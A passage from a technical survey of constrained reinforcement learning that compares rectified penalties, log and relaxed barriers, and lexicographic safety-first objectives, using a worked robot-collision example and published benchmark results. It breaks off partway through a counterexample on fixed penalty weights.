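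A second theorem limits how large κ should be. The exact problem depends on the states that the new policy will visit, but the batch contains only states that the old policy visited. The worst-case error from using the old policy's states grows in proportion to κ and to the square root of the divergence between the two policies. So κ has to be at least λ* but not much larger, and nobody knows λ* in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest either raising κ step by step up to a maximum or rescaling the advantages to a standard range so that one value of κ can work for several tasks. They used the second method, with κ = 20.

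The P3O paper compares its method with PPO-Lagrangian and with FOCOPS, another method that learns a multiplier. In the circle task, a four-legged robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay in a narrow zone. The gather task is the one with apples and bombs. The table gives means over five runs with 95% intervals.

| Method | Circle: return | Circle: cost (limit 50) | Gather: return | Gather: cost (limit 0.5) |
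|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 ± 11.7 | 46.2 ± 7.5 | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 ± 52.1 | 27.7 ± 7.3 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 ± 19.9 | 34.5 ± 11.2 | 3.14 ± 0.79 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

P3O's return was about a third higher than PPO-Lagrangian's on both tasks. On the circle task, PPO-Lagrangian incurred little more than half of the allowed cost, which probably explains part of the gap. A better-tuned multiplier might have brought it closer to the limit, and the comparison did not include PID. The gather result is stronger evidence for P3O, because all three methods finished close to the limit and P3O still had a much higher return.

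In a later comparison in *CSPO*, P3O again had a higher return than the plain multiplier on Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot (1,255 against 607), but PID had the highest at 1,579. All three met the limit, though the intervals are wide. These results show that a fixed rectified penalty can compete with a plain multiplier, but not whether it can match a well-damped one.

### Problems at the limit

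Exactness depends on a kink in the objective. At a collision rate of 0.25, the slope jumps from 2 to 2 − κ without passing through zero, so ordinary gradient steps do not settle there. Suppose each update changes the collision rate by 0.01 times the slope. With κ = 4, the rate alternates between about 0.24 and 0.26. With κ = 20, one update lowers the rate from 0.26 to 0.08, and it takes seven more to return to about 0.26. The average rate over this cycle is 0.18. Smaller steps, or the limits that PPO places on each policy change, shrink the jumps but also slow learning.

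The rectified penalty therefore also uses feedback. It switches on and off according to a measurement but, unlike a learned multiplier, does not depend on past violations.

Measurement noise causes a further problem. When the collision rate is near 0.25, a batch of 100 runs estimates it with a standard error of about 0.04. A robot exactly at the limit therefore seems to exceed it in about half the batches, and a robot slightly below the limit still triggers the penalty in some. Over many small updates, the robot settles where κ times the share of penalised batches equals the slope of the frontier. The last column below gives the result for normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.04.

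| Coefficient | Weighted sum: collision rate | Rectified, exact measurement | Rectified, noisy measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

With noise, the final collision rate again depends on κ, though only mildly, and the theoretical minimum of 2 is no longer enough. Raising the coefficient from 2 to 20 lowers the rate by a third under the noisy rectified penalty, compared with 99% under the weighted sum. Larger batches reduce the effect but require more episodes per update. P3O's batches contained 30 episodes.

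The weighted sum avoids this distortion because it doesn't require checking whether the policy is above the limit. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that noise also makes learned multipliers fluctuate. But a multiplier adds up violations from many batches, so many of the errors cancel.

Very large coefficients cause problems even when the measurement is accurate. The reward-range bound requires κ = 200 for an excess of 0.01. At that value, the reward contributes only 1% as much as the penalty to the slope just above the limit. Nearly the whole update then goes into lowering the cost, and the agent learns from the reward only while the penalty is off. Any error in the estimated cost gradient is also multiplied by 200. *CSPO* makes this criticism of P3O.

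Squaring the excess removes the kink because the penalty then grows gradually from zero. Peng and colleagues show that a squared penalty is a purely proportional controller, so it also falls to zero at the limit. If the penalty is half of K times the squared excess, K = 10 leaves the workshop robot at 0.41, as before. Raising K to 100 brings it down to 0.27, but no finite K brings it to the limit of 0.25.

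Like the augmented Lagrangian, *CSPO* restores exactness by adding a learned multiplier, so the developer again has a multiplier to update. It also divides the penalty by the squared length of the cost gradient, which makes the correction smaller where the cost is more sensitive to changes in the policy.

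## The case for barrier methods

Rectified penalties and multipliers that start at zero have no effect until the policy violates the limit. A barrier method adds a term to the objective that falls without bound as the cost approaches its limit, so the pressure to lower the cost grows while the policy is still safe. If training starts from a safe policy and every update is small enough, every policy during training stays within the limit. A barrier method also has no multiplier to learn, so the developer doesn't have to choose a dual step size, and there is no running sum of violations to lag behind the cost and make it oscillate.

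### Interior-point Policy Optimization

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, add a barrier to PPO. The ideal penalty would be zero for a permitted policy and infinite for any other, but gradient methods cannot use such a jump. Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) approximates it with a logarithm. For one limit, it maximises

J_R(π) + (1/t)·log(d − J_C(π))

where t is a positive constant that the developer chooses. (It is the inverse of the constant μ in the table of methods.) As t grows, the barrier has less effect on policies well inside the limit. With a margin of 0.01, the barrier subtracts 0.23 from the objective if t is 20 and 0.046 if t is 100.

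In each round, the algorithm runs a batch of episodes, estimates the average cost and the advantages, and takes gradient steps on this objective. The gradient is

∇J_R − [1/(t(d − J_C))]·∇J_C

The barrier's implied multiplier is 1/(t(d − J_C)), the multiplier with which a Lagrangian method would make the same update. The algorithm computes it from the current margin. In the workshop with t = 20, the implied multiplier is 0.2 for a parked robot, 1 at a collision rate of 0.20, 5 at 0.24 and 50 at 0.249.

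A robot that starts out parked therefore speeds up until the slope of the frontier equals the implied multiplier:

1/√c = 1/(20(0.25 − c))

The solution has a collision rate of 0.226 and a return of 0.951. Its implied multiplier is 2.10, slightly above λ* = 2, because the frontier is a little steeper at that collision rate than at the limit.

| t | Collision rate | Return | Implied multiplier | Shortfall from the best return | 1/t |
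|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.414 | 4.83 | 0.586 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.820 | 2.44 | 0.180 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.226 | 0.951 | 2.10 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.245 | 0.990 | 2.02 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

A large t sacrifices little reward, but the barrier acts only very close to the limit. With t = 1,000, the implied multiplier reaches 2 only when the margin has shrunk to 0.0005, and an ordinary gradient step can easily cross that distance. Liu and colleagues also found that a larger t slowed convergence.

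### The bound on lost reward

In every row of the table, the shortfall is less than 1/t. Liu and colleagues present this bound as a theorem for m limits, where the shortfall is at most m/t. For a single limit, the proof has four steps.

1. At the barrier's solution, the gradient above is zero. The same policy therefore has zero gradient for the Lagrangian whose multiplier is the implied one.
2. The policy therefore maximises that Lagrangian.
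3. The value of the Lagrangian there is the policy's return plus the implied multiplier times the margin. The margin cancels, which leaves the return plus 1/t.
4. The maximum of a Lagrangian is never below the best permitted return, because a permitted policy's Lagrangian score is at least its return. The best permitted return is therefore at most the policy's return plus 1/t.

In the workshop, the Lagrangian with a multiplier of 2.10 peaks at 1.001 (0.951 + 0.05), slightly above the true optimum of 1.

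The second step is valid only for convex problems, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. Suppose the robot could also use a cautious driving style with a return of 0.5 and a collision rate of 0.05, and that any small change from this style lowers the return. Training could stop near this peak, where the gradient of the barrier objective is zero, and lose about 0.5 in return, although the theorem's bound on the loss is 0.05. The theorem also concerns PPO's clipped objective, which estimates the effect of one update, so even in a convex problem the theorem does not directly bound the return of the final policy.

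*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) replaces convexity with conditions on the policy class. Roughly, any change to the parameters that affects the action probabilities must affect them by some minimum amount, and the class must represent advantages well. Under these conditions, a policy where the barrier objective is almost flat has a return close to the best permitted, apart from an error that depends on how well the class represents the advantages.

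### The original experiments

Liu and colleagues compared IPO with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and primal-dual optimisation (PDO). At every update, CPO solves an approximate version of the constrained problem within a small region around the current policy, which requires second-order derivatives. PDO learns a multiplier, and Liu and colleagues gave it the same PPO objective as IPO. They ran each method with ten random seeds on tasks with two kinds of limit.

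| Task | Reward | Safety cost | Limit on discounted total | Limit on average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | collecting apples (2 available) | bombs collected (8 present) | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Point-Circle | running round a circle | leaving a smaller safe region | 5 | 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah-Safe | running | breaking a speed limit | 50 | not tested |
| Mars-Rover | crossing a grid in few steps | falling into a hole | not tested | 0.01 |

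With limits on the discounted total cost, IPO finished with more reward and less cost than CPO on all three tasks, though CPO converged faster. PDO eventually found an equally good policy on Point-Gather, but varied more during training. It did worst on Point-Circle, and on HalfCheetah-Safe it stayed under the limit but earned the least reward. With limits on the average cost per step, which CPO does not support, IPO met the limit on all three tasks and PDO sometimes exceeded it.

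Liu and colleagues tuned the PDO baseline themselves, with a grid search over the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. They attribute its failure on Point-Circle to a bad choice of 0.01 for both, so that result shows only that a badly set multiplier performs badly. The experiments also predate the PID controller, so they provide little evidence about well-damped multipliers.

A separate test on Point-Gather varied the settings of PDO and IPO. PDO's results changed with the starting multiplier (0.01 to 0.1) and the learning rate (0.001 to 0.01). For IPO, a larger t consistently gave more reward and more cost, so a developer can tune t by binary search, raising it if the policy is well under the limit and lowering it if the policy breaks the limit. Liu and colleagues start from the largest discounted return the task allows and report that a few trials are enough. However, each trial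 is a full training run, and a developer can tune a fixed weighted-sum coefficient the same way.

In another experiment, with the Point-Gather limit loosened to one bomb, CPO's policy collected about one bomb per episode and IPO's about 0.25. Each earned nearly as much reward as its unconstrained counterpart. IPO's barrier slightly rewards a policy for collecting fewer bombs even when it is well inside the limit, which may explain part of the difference. IPO also met separate limits on bombs and mines at the same time in all three settings tested, and it still found a satisfactory policy with moderate random noise added to the robot's actions.

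### Policies outside the barrier

A negative number has no real logarithm, so IPO's objective is undefined for a policy that breaks the limit. The gradient formula still gives a value there, but it has the wrong sign. At a collision rate of 0.30 with t = 20, the implied multiplier is −1, so the update would reward the robot for collisions.

Training often starts in this region. A randomly initialised policy in Point-Gather collected about 0.8 bombs, eight times the limit in the main experiment, and the published algorithm has no step for this case. Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *P2BPO*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2024, call the assumption of a safe starting policy unrealistic. The workshop can start with a parked robot, but where no safe policy is available, training has to lower the cost first, and it is not safe while it does so. (Tightening the limit below the current cost during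 training causes the same problem.)

Noise can also make a safe policy appear unsafe. At the solution for t = 20, the margin is 0.024, which is smaller than the standard error of a 100-run batch. In about three batches out of ten, the measured rate is at or above the limit, so the logarithm is undefined. Smaller errors also distort the implied multiplier, which is inversely proportional to the margin. If the algorithm measures half the true margin, the multiplier doubles from 2.1 to 4.2.

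A relaxed barrier avoids the undefined region by replacing the logarithm with a straight line near the limit and beyond it. Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, use one to fine-tune language models. Their weight on the cost is

μ / max(d − J_C, μ²)

This weight equals the ordinary implied multiplier until the margin shrinks to μ², and then stays at 1/μ. With μ = 0.05, the workshop robot still settles at 0.226, but if it exceeds the limit, a weight of 20 pushes it back. Beyond the limit, the relaxed barrier acts as a fixed penalty, so its maximum weight has to exceed λ* to keep the best policy within the limit. For the robot, this requires μ below 0.5. With μ = 1, the weight is 1 everywhere, and the best policy collides on every run.

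Dhillon and colleagues start with a large μ and reduce it at every training step, since starting with a small one makes training unstable. The model may therefore break its limits early in training. The schedule improves the final solution but gives up the barrier's main advantage, which is safety during training. Dhillon and colleagues also acknowledge that convergence is not guaranteed for their problem.

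The permeable barrier of Dey and colleagues uses a function called softplus, which looks like the rectified penalty with its corner rounded off. A small part of the penalty extends below the limit and fades as the margin grows. If κ is the penalty coefficient, the weight on the cost can be written as

κ / (1 + e^(−β(J_C − d)))

The weight is κ/2 at the limit, approaches κ well above it, and approaches zero well below it. A larger β makes the change more abrupt. With κ = 20, the workshop robot settles at a collision rate of about 0.15 for β = 20 and 0.23 for β = 100. In tests on a simulated humanoid, Dey and colleagues found that β = 10 worked better than β = 1, which made the cost oscillate and the policy overcautious, and better than β = 100, which made the cost fluctuate around the limit.

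P2BPO also adapts its penalty coefficient during training, using the standard update for a learned multiplier. Its success is therefore evidence for combining a smooth penalty with a learned coefficient, not for removing the multiplier.

### Benchmark results

Dey and colleagues trained nine methods on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, using three random seeds. IPO exceeded the limit on seven tasks, with a cost of 54 on one running task and 143 on the hardest navigation task. P2BPO exceeded it on one, with a cost of 27. On the other seven, P2BPO had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit. Dey and colleagues used the same settings for each method on every task, whereas Liu and colleagues recommend choosing t separately for each task.

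The comparison in *CSPO* covers nine tasks with five seeds and the same limit. Again IPO usually ended above the limit, though by less.

| Method | Tasks above the limit (of 9) | Highest cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 8 | 34.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 30.5 |
| C-TRPO | 3 | 34.8 |

IPO exceeded the cost limit by less than 4 in six of its eight violations. It did badly on Hopper, the one-legged robot, with a return of 186 compared with 1,692 for *CSPO*'s own method. C-TRPO builds the barrier into the measure of distance between the old and new policies, so that the region it searches should contain only safe policies. It met the limit on all five locomotion tasks, often by a wide margin, but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks.

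In theory, a barrier method finishes below the limit. One likely reason for IPO's violations is that any practical implementation needs a rule for policies outside the barrier. If that rule caps the weight below λ*, the policy can settle above the limit. These tables are good evidence against using IPO with default settings, but weaker evidence against barriers that start from a safe policy and control their step sizes.

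Comparisons on language models are more even. Dhillon and colleagues report that their barrier and a learned multiplier both satisfied the constraints, but the barrier did better on the main task. In their experience, the multiplier was "extremely sensitive to the choice of the learning rate". Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared a relaxed barrier with a learned multiplier on five models and four pairs of objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The multiplier scored higher on the main objective in 14 of the 20 combinations, the barrier in 4, and they tied in 2. But no difference exceeded 0.05, and the standard deviations were mostly between 0.02 and 0.05. The gap was larger when they trained one model on three objectives at once, with helpfulness of 0.39 for the multiplier and 0.30 for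 the barrier.

### Guaranteed safety during training

The main advantage of a barrier is safe exploration, which Ni and Kamgarpour define as requiring every policy produced during training to meet every limit. Average reward and final cost do not measure this. Most guarantees for learned multipliers cover only the average over training, so individual policies may still break a limit.

Ni and Kamgarpour analyse a barrier method that estimates the margins and gradients from sampled runs and adapts its step size to them. They prove that, with high probability, every policy during training stays within the limits and the last one is close to optimal. The method needs no simulator that can restart from arbitrary states. The number of samples it needs to come within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the best comparable method with a learned multiplier, the number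 grows as 1/ε⁴, but that method guarantees zero violation only on average. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, keeping every policy within the limits therefore takes about a hundred times as many samples.

Part of this drawback comes from having to verify a small margin. To confirm by two standard errors that the workshop robot is within its limit, a developer needs about 1,200 runs per batch at the solution for t = 20 and about 30,000 at the solution for t = 100, where the margin is 0.005.

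*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to training on human judgements. People may test or use a language model before its training ends, so unsafe intermediate versions can do harm. Developers usually fine-tune on example answers first, so a reasonably safe starting model is often available.

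Their method never observes a numerical reward or cost. Each round has three parts:

1. Evaluators judge whether individual responses are safe. The algorithm estimates the margin from the share of positive answers, then subtracts an allowance for error. Underestimating the margin makes the barrier push harder.
2. The algorithm changes the policy slightly in many random directions. Evaluators compare responses from the original and altered policies, and their choices show which directions improve helpfulness or safety. Both responses use the same random seed, which reduces noise in the comparison.
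3. The algorithm limits the step so that no margin loses more than half its value in one update. A margin of 0.024 can fall to 0.012 but not to zero.

The guarantee also covers the altered policies, because evaluators see their responses too. It assumes that the starting policy meets every limit with some margin and that, near the boundary, some small change to the policy always increases every margin that is close to zero.

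In a small artificial problem with three limits, about two thirds of the policies from a learned-multiplier method broke a limit during training, and none of the barrier method's did. Chen and colleagues then trained a language model with three billion parameters, using separate reward and cost models to simulate the evaluators. Across three seeds, 43.5% of the multiplier method's policies were over the limit, while the barrier method's policies stayed within it by an estimated margin of at least 0.025. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74 with the barrier and to 2.94 with the multiplier.

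Even the multiplier policies that met the limit averaged 2.86 for helpfulness. If only the final model matters, a developer could therefore train with the multiplier, keep a version that meets the limit, and get a more helpful model than the barrier produced.

The method is also far from practical use on a full model. Chen and colleagues froze the language model and trained an adapter with eight parameters. At their batch sizes, 300 rounds require about 157 million simulated judgements. One term in their bound on the number of judgements grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters, so doubling the adapter's size would multiply that term by 32.

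## The case for putting safety strictly first

A limit on the average cost permits costs up to that limit. The workshop robot may collide on a quarter of its runs, and a learned multiplier, a rectified penalty or a barrier will train it to use most or all of that quarter. A weighted sum instead trades collisions against reward at a fixed rate. With w = 4, one more collision is worthwhile whenever it brings more than 4 units of reward. Someone who believes that no amount of reward justifies a collision will reject both approaches. For that person, every finite coefficient is too small, and the right objective ranks avoiding collisions strictly above earning reward.

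A lexicographic order always ranks the policy with the lower safety cost higher and compares returns only when safety costs are equal, just as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. The developer doesn't have to decide how much reward would justify a given amount of harm, and rescaling the reward doesn't change the ranking.

### Why one reward cannot express the priority

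In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences between gambles amount to maximising the average of a single number. Four conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.
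- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Giving safety strict priority violates continuity. Let A be a safe delivery of ten parts, B a safe delivery of one part, and C a collision. Continuity requires some probability of collision at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Under strict priority, the gamble is worse than B if there is any chance of a collision and better than B if there is none, so no such probability exists.

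In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) call this condition Safety First. They assume the first three axioms, with continuity only among safe outcomes, and prove that such preferences are equivalent to comparing pairs of numbers lexicographically. A safe outcome gets the pair (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). A gamble gets the average of its outcomes' pairs, weighted by probability, so its first number is minus the probability of harm. The proof extends a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, who showed that dropping continuity leads to utilities that are lists of numbers instead of single numbers.

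No formula that combines cost and return into a single score can rank policies by cost first and use return only to break ties. Suppose one could. At each cost between 0 and 1, two policies with different returns would have different scores, which form the ends of an interval. Intervals for different costs could not overlap, because any policy with a lower cost must score higher. Each interval contains a fraction, so every cost could be matched with a different fraction. Fractions can be listed one after another, so the costs could be listed too, which is impossible for the real numbers between 0 and 1.

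This result is narrower than it sounds, because training only requires the best policy to score highest. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. If the workshop robot's collision rate could only be a whole-number percentage, any weight above 20 would make keeping it parked the best policy. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) treats priority as a requirement on the values of individual actions, and similarly requires only that forbidden actions score below the best permitted one. But when the collision rate can take any value, the best policy under a weight of w has a collision rate of 1/w², so even w = 1,000 leaves one collision per million runs.

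Strict priority also has a practical advantage over a limit on the average. If half of all runs start in bay A and half in bay B, a limit of 0.25 allows the robot to collide on half its runs from A, provided it never collides from B. If every run then starts in A, the same behaviour breaks the limit. The best policy for a constrained problem can therefore depend on where runs start, and may have to choose actions at random. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a discounted lexicographic problem with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that is best from every starting state and never randomises.

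### The parked robot

In the workshop, only a parked robot has no collisions, and its return is 0. Strict priority therefore selects the parked robot, and the reward plays no part in the choice. Strict priority also ranks a robot with a collision rate of 0.100 and a return of 0.10 above one with a rate of 0.101 and a return of 0.64, a ranking few workshop managers would agree with. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves say that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

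The usual remedy is a tolerance. The developer finds the lowest achievable cost, C_min, and lets reward decide among all policies with

J_C(π) ≤ C_min + τ

Since C_min is 0 in the workshop, a tolerance of τ = 0.25 makes the problem the same as the constrained one, with a collision rate of 0.25 and a return of 1. The policy can again accept more collisions to get more reward, so the original argument for strict priority no longer applies.

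A tolerance differs from a fixed limit when some harm is unavoidable. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, call the tolerance slack (arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time) and the fixed limit a threshold (arriving within 30 minutes). Suppose forklifts hit even a parked robot on 10% of runs. A slack of 0.25 then permits a collision rate of 0.35, while a threshold of 0.25 permits only 0.25.

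The thresholded order first minimises max(J_C, d) and then maximises the return. If forklifts hit the parked robot on 30% of runs, the constrained problem has no solution and a learned multiplier grows without bound, but the thresholded order still selects the safest policy available, whose collision rate is 0.30. This helps a developer who wants a system to be as safe as possible without knowing how safe it can be. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) also emphasises this case.

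### When a safe policy can still do the task

Suppose the workshop also has a fenced detour on which collisions are impossible, and a robot using it earns 0.8. Strict priority then selects the detour. A limit of 0.25 would allow a return of at least 1, so the robot gives up some output to avoid all collisions, but it still does its job. Strict priority is attractive in problems like this. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate it with a route past a dangerous region, where the lexicographic solution goes round the region and the penalised solution cuts through it. They also suggest using it to make staying inside a sandbox an AI system's first objective. A sandbox is a restricted environment, but a system can often do a great deal of useful work inside one.

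However, a finite weight may also work in these cases. With a weight of w, the robot can score at most 1/w on the direct route, while the detour scores 0.8 at any weight. The detour therefore scores higher whenever the weight is above 1.25. Strict priority has the advantage that nobody needs to know this threshold.

A cost limit of zero describes the same policy, but the other methods handle it less well. A log barrier is undefined at that limit because no policy has a cost below zero. A learned multiplier can rise but never fall, because the cost is never below the limit. If the detour is available, the multiplier stops rising once it passes 1.25 and the collisions cease, but in the original workshop it would rise forever.

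### Algorithms that learn a priority

Skalse and colleagues developed two families of algorithms. The value-based family learns a separate Q-function for each objective, which predicts the future total after taking a given action in a given state. To choose an action, the agent:

1. finds the action with the best predicted safety;
2. keeps every action whose predicted safety is within a tolerance τ of that best value;
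3. picks the action with the highest predicted reward among those it kept.

The agent occasionally acts at random to explore. It updates its reward predictions on the assumption that later actions will all pass the safety step.

They prove that this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying all of them, and τ is smaller than any nonzero difference in value between actions. They call the last condition quite strong, because nobody knows those differences in advance. For other tolerances, they prove that the final loss of safety is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This bound is larger than τ because the agent can give up τ at every step. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 the bound is 1, which in the workshop would not rule out a collision on every run.

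The policy-gradient family optimises safety first and records the cost it reaches, C_best. It then maximises reward while holding the cost near that level with a Lagrange multiplier. Written in terms of cost, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − C_best − τ))

This is the standard learned multiplier, except that the algorithm measures the limit itself, so the lexicographic method partly relies on the technique it is meant to be an alternative to. In practice, both stages run at the same time, with smaller steps for reward. Each update then follows a weighted sum of the two objectives, and the weight on safety relative to reward is λ plus the ratio of the safety step size to the reward step size. The convergence proof requires this ratio to grow without bound, so the algorithm approaches strict priority by giving safety an increasingly large but always finite weight.

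*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on previously recorded data, so the agent does no harm by exploring. It first adjusts the policy to lower the cost, then to raise the reward. The second phase still uses a cost limit chosen by the developer and a multiplier that rises with the violation. Yang and colleagues say that setting this weight by hand can be time-consuming and depends on the task.

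### The comparison with constrained methods

Skalse and colleagues compared three of their lexicographic algorithms with three constrained baselines, running each ten times per environment. LDQN is value-based, while LA2C and LPPO use policy gradients. Of the baselines, RCPO learns a multiplier, AproPO keeps both reward and cost within chosen ranges, and VaR_AC tries to keep the cost under its limit with a probability of at least 95%. The lexicographic algorithms had no cost limit and minimised the cost first. The rankings below are based on the learning curves.

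| Environment | Baselines' cost limit | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe: swing up a pole without leaving a safe zone | 10 | all quite safe except VaR_AC | among the safe methods, LDQN highest, then RCPO and AproPO, then LA2C and LPPO |
| GridNav: reach a goal while avoiding unsafe squares | 5 | LDQN safest, AproPO poor, the rest similar | LA2C and LPPO highest, RCPO low, LDQN none |
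| Intersection: drive through dense traffic | 1 | all about as bad as a random driver | LA2C and RCPO highest |

The best evidence for the lexicographic approach comes from GridNav, where LA2C and LPPO got more reward than RCPO at similar safety. LDQN's result there is another case of staying safe by doing little. On CartSafe, LA2C and LPPO lowered the cost further than the task required and got less reward as a result. The baselines were allowed to incur some cost, so these comparisons are also between different objectives. A baseline with a tighter limit might have matched the lexicographic methods.

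Skalse and colleagues say the agents in Intersection failed gracefully, because they still improved on the second objective when the first was too difficult. The car learned to reach its destination but still collided about as often as a random driver, and a developer who cares most about safety might prefer a car that stops.

### How thresholds fail

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, an older value-based method, treats all actions that meet the safety threshold as equally safe. One problem is that the threshold applies to a whole episode, while a Q-function predicts only future cost. If a robot with a limit of 25 unsafe steps has already taken 20, it has 5 left, but a rule based on future cost still allows it 25 more. Tercan and Prabhu credit earlier researchers with finding that the method fails when the main objective accumulates during the episode, as most safety costs do. Adding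 the cost so far to what the agent observes, as Jiang and colleagues do, would supply the missing information.

Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a small maze. The agent's first objective was to reach a goal, the only source of reward for that objective, and its second was to avoid penalty tiles. With discounting, actions far from the goal have lower values, so only the last move can meet a threshold set at the full reward, and the agent ignores the tiles everywhere else. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold because the agent could still reach the goal later, so it avoids the tiles but has no reason ever to reach the goal. A safety objective such as reaching a charging station in time could fail in the same way.

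A gradient-based lexicographic algorithm improves the first objective until it meets its threshold and then follows the gradient of the second. If that direction would harm the first objective, the algorithm replaces it with the closest direction that makes an angle of at most 90° − Δ with the first objective's gradient. With Δ = 0, the first objective stays level for an infinitesimal step, but a finite step can still lower it if the objective is curved. A positive Δ adds a margin by requiring some improvement in both objectives. If no such direction exists, training stops. For example, if a workshop robot learns to slow down until its collision rate reaches 0.25, training would stop there because any gain in reward would then mean more collisions.

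On the maze where the thresholded method failed, 4 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. On another maze, where avoiding costly tiles came first, 7 of 10 did. The older method could not solve these problems, but a failure rate of 30% to 60% is still high for small mazes. Tercan and Prabhu suggest that noisy gradients may be a weakness and that a more stable base algorithm could help.

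### Removing unsafe actions from the choice

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, first train an agent on safety alone. The training favours varied behaviour, so the agent learns many nearly optimal actions for each state. For the second task, the agent may use only actions whose safety value is within ε of the best. The combined value of an action is

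Q(s, a) = log c(s, a) + Q₂(s, a)

where c is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for any other, and Q₂ is the value for the second task. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, no amount of reward can make a forbidden action attractive. Rietz and colleagues describe this as turning a lexicographic problem into one with a single reward. It does not contradict the impossibility result, because minus infinity is not a real number and the tolerance ε relaxes the strict order.

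In a simulated test of the method, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. Combining the two separately trained tasks gave an agent that never collided but sometimes got stuck inside the U. After further training on existing data, it learned to drive out and around the obstacle, and performed about as well as a path planner.

Rietz and colleagues also compared their method with five other approaches. Three of these learned to avoid the obstacle before learning to reach the goal, as their own method did, and the other two learned both tasks at once. Only Rietz and colleagues' method kept collisions at zero while learning to reach the goal. One alternative replaced the strict filter with a finite penalty for forbidden actions, and its agent began to collide again. This is direct evidence for a strict filter over the penalty they tried, though a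 larger penalty might have worked. The filtered agent also earned less reward for reaching the goal, since it could not take shortcuts through the obstacle. None of the alternatives used a learned multiplier with a cost limit, so the experiment does not show whether that approach is better than a strict filter.

### Slack and noise

Critics object that exact ties almost never appear in measured data. Suppose two workshop policies both have a true collision rate of 0.10 and the developer tests each on 100 runs. Their measured rates will differ about nine times out of ten, and a strict comparison will then pick the policy that happened to have fewer collisions, whatever its return.

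Skalse and colleagues use slack to absorb such errors. They recommend reducing it slowly, because if it shrinks faster than the estimates settle, the agent may permanently reject an action that is really as safe as the best one. When they varied LDQN's slack from 0 to 1 on CartSafe, its performance changed fairly gradually, so the exact value may not matter much there. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that the developer must choose ε by hand on the scale of the predicted values. They suggest examining those values in a few important states and setting ε low enough to exclude unwanted actions.

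Coarse scores can create ties between a language model's answers on safety, which lets a second objective decide between them. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *SPA*, consider it infeasible to optimise harmlessness fully before helpfulness. Instead, they have a model score its own answers and train it to prefer the more harmless of two, or the more helpful if they tie on harmlessness. They leave out pairs with nearly equal scores. On one set of prompts, this raised an eight-billion-parameter model's harmlessness from 8.22 to 8.85 and its helpfulness from 6.09 to 6.22. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples gave 9.79 for harmlessness and 3.20 for helpfulness. A strict safety-first ranking would prefer this second model, although its helpfulness score is only about half as high.

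Defenders can reply that slack for measurement error differs from an allowance for harm because it can shrink as data accumulate. The reply is strongest where a harmless policy exists, since two robots that never collide will tie exactly at zero collisions in every test. But a robot that collides once in a thousand runs will also show zero collisions in about 90% of 100-run tests. The developer needs about 3,000 runs without a collision to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand.

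## Whether a fixed coefficient can reach the constrained solution

A fixed weight of 2, equal to λ*, puts the workshop robot exactly at its collision limit of 0.25, so in that problem it gives the same solution as the constraint. One side of the dispute holds that this is true in general and that a developer only has to find the right weight. Ramirez and colleagues reply that many problems have no such weight. They accept the equivalence when the loss and the cost are both convex in the parameters being trained, but neural networks rarely meet that condition.

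### A problem that no weight solves

Their counterexample has one variable, x, between 0 and π/2. The task is to minimise the loss cos x while keeping the safety cost sin x at or below a limit ε. The loss falls and the cost rises as x grows, so the solution is the largest permitted value, x = arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, this is 0.524 (30 degrees), with a loss of 0.866. The optimal multiplier is ε/√(1 − ε²), which is 0.577 for ε = 0.5.

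With a fixed weight w, training instead minimises

cos x + w·sin x

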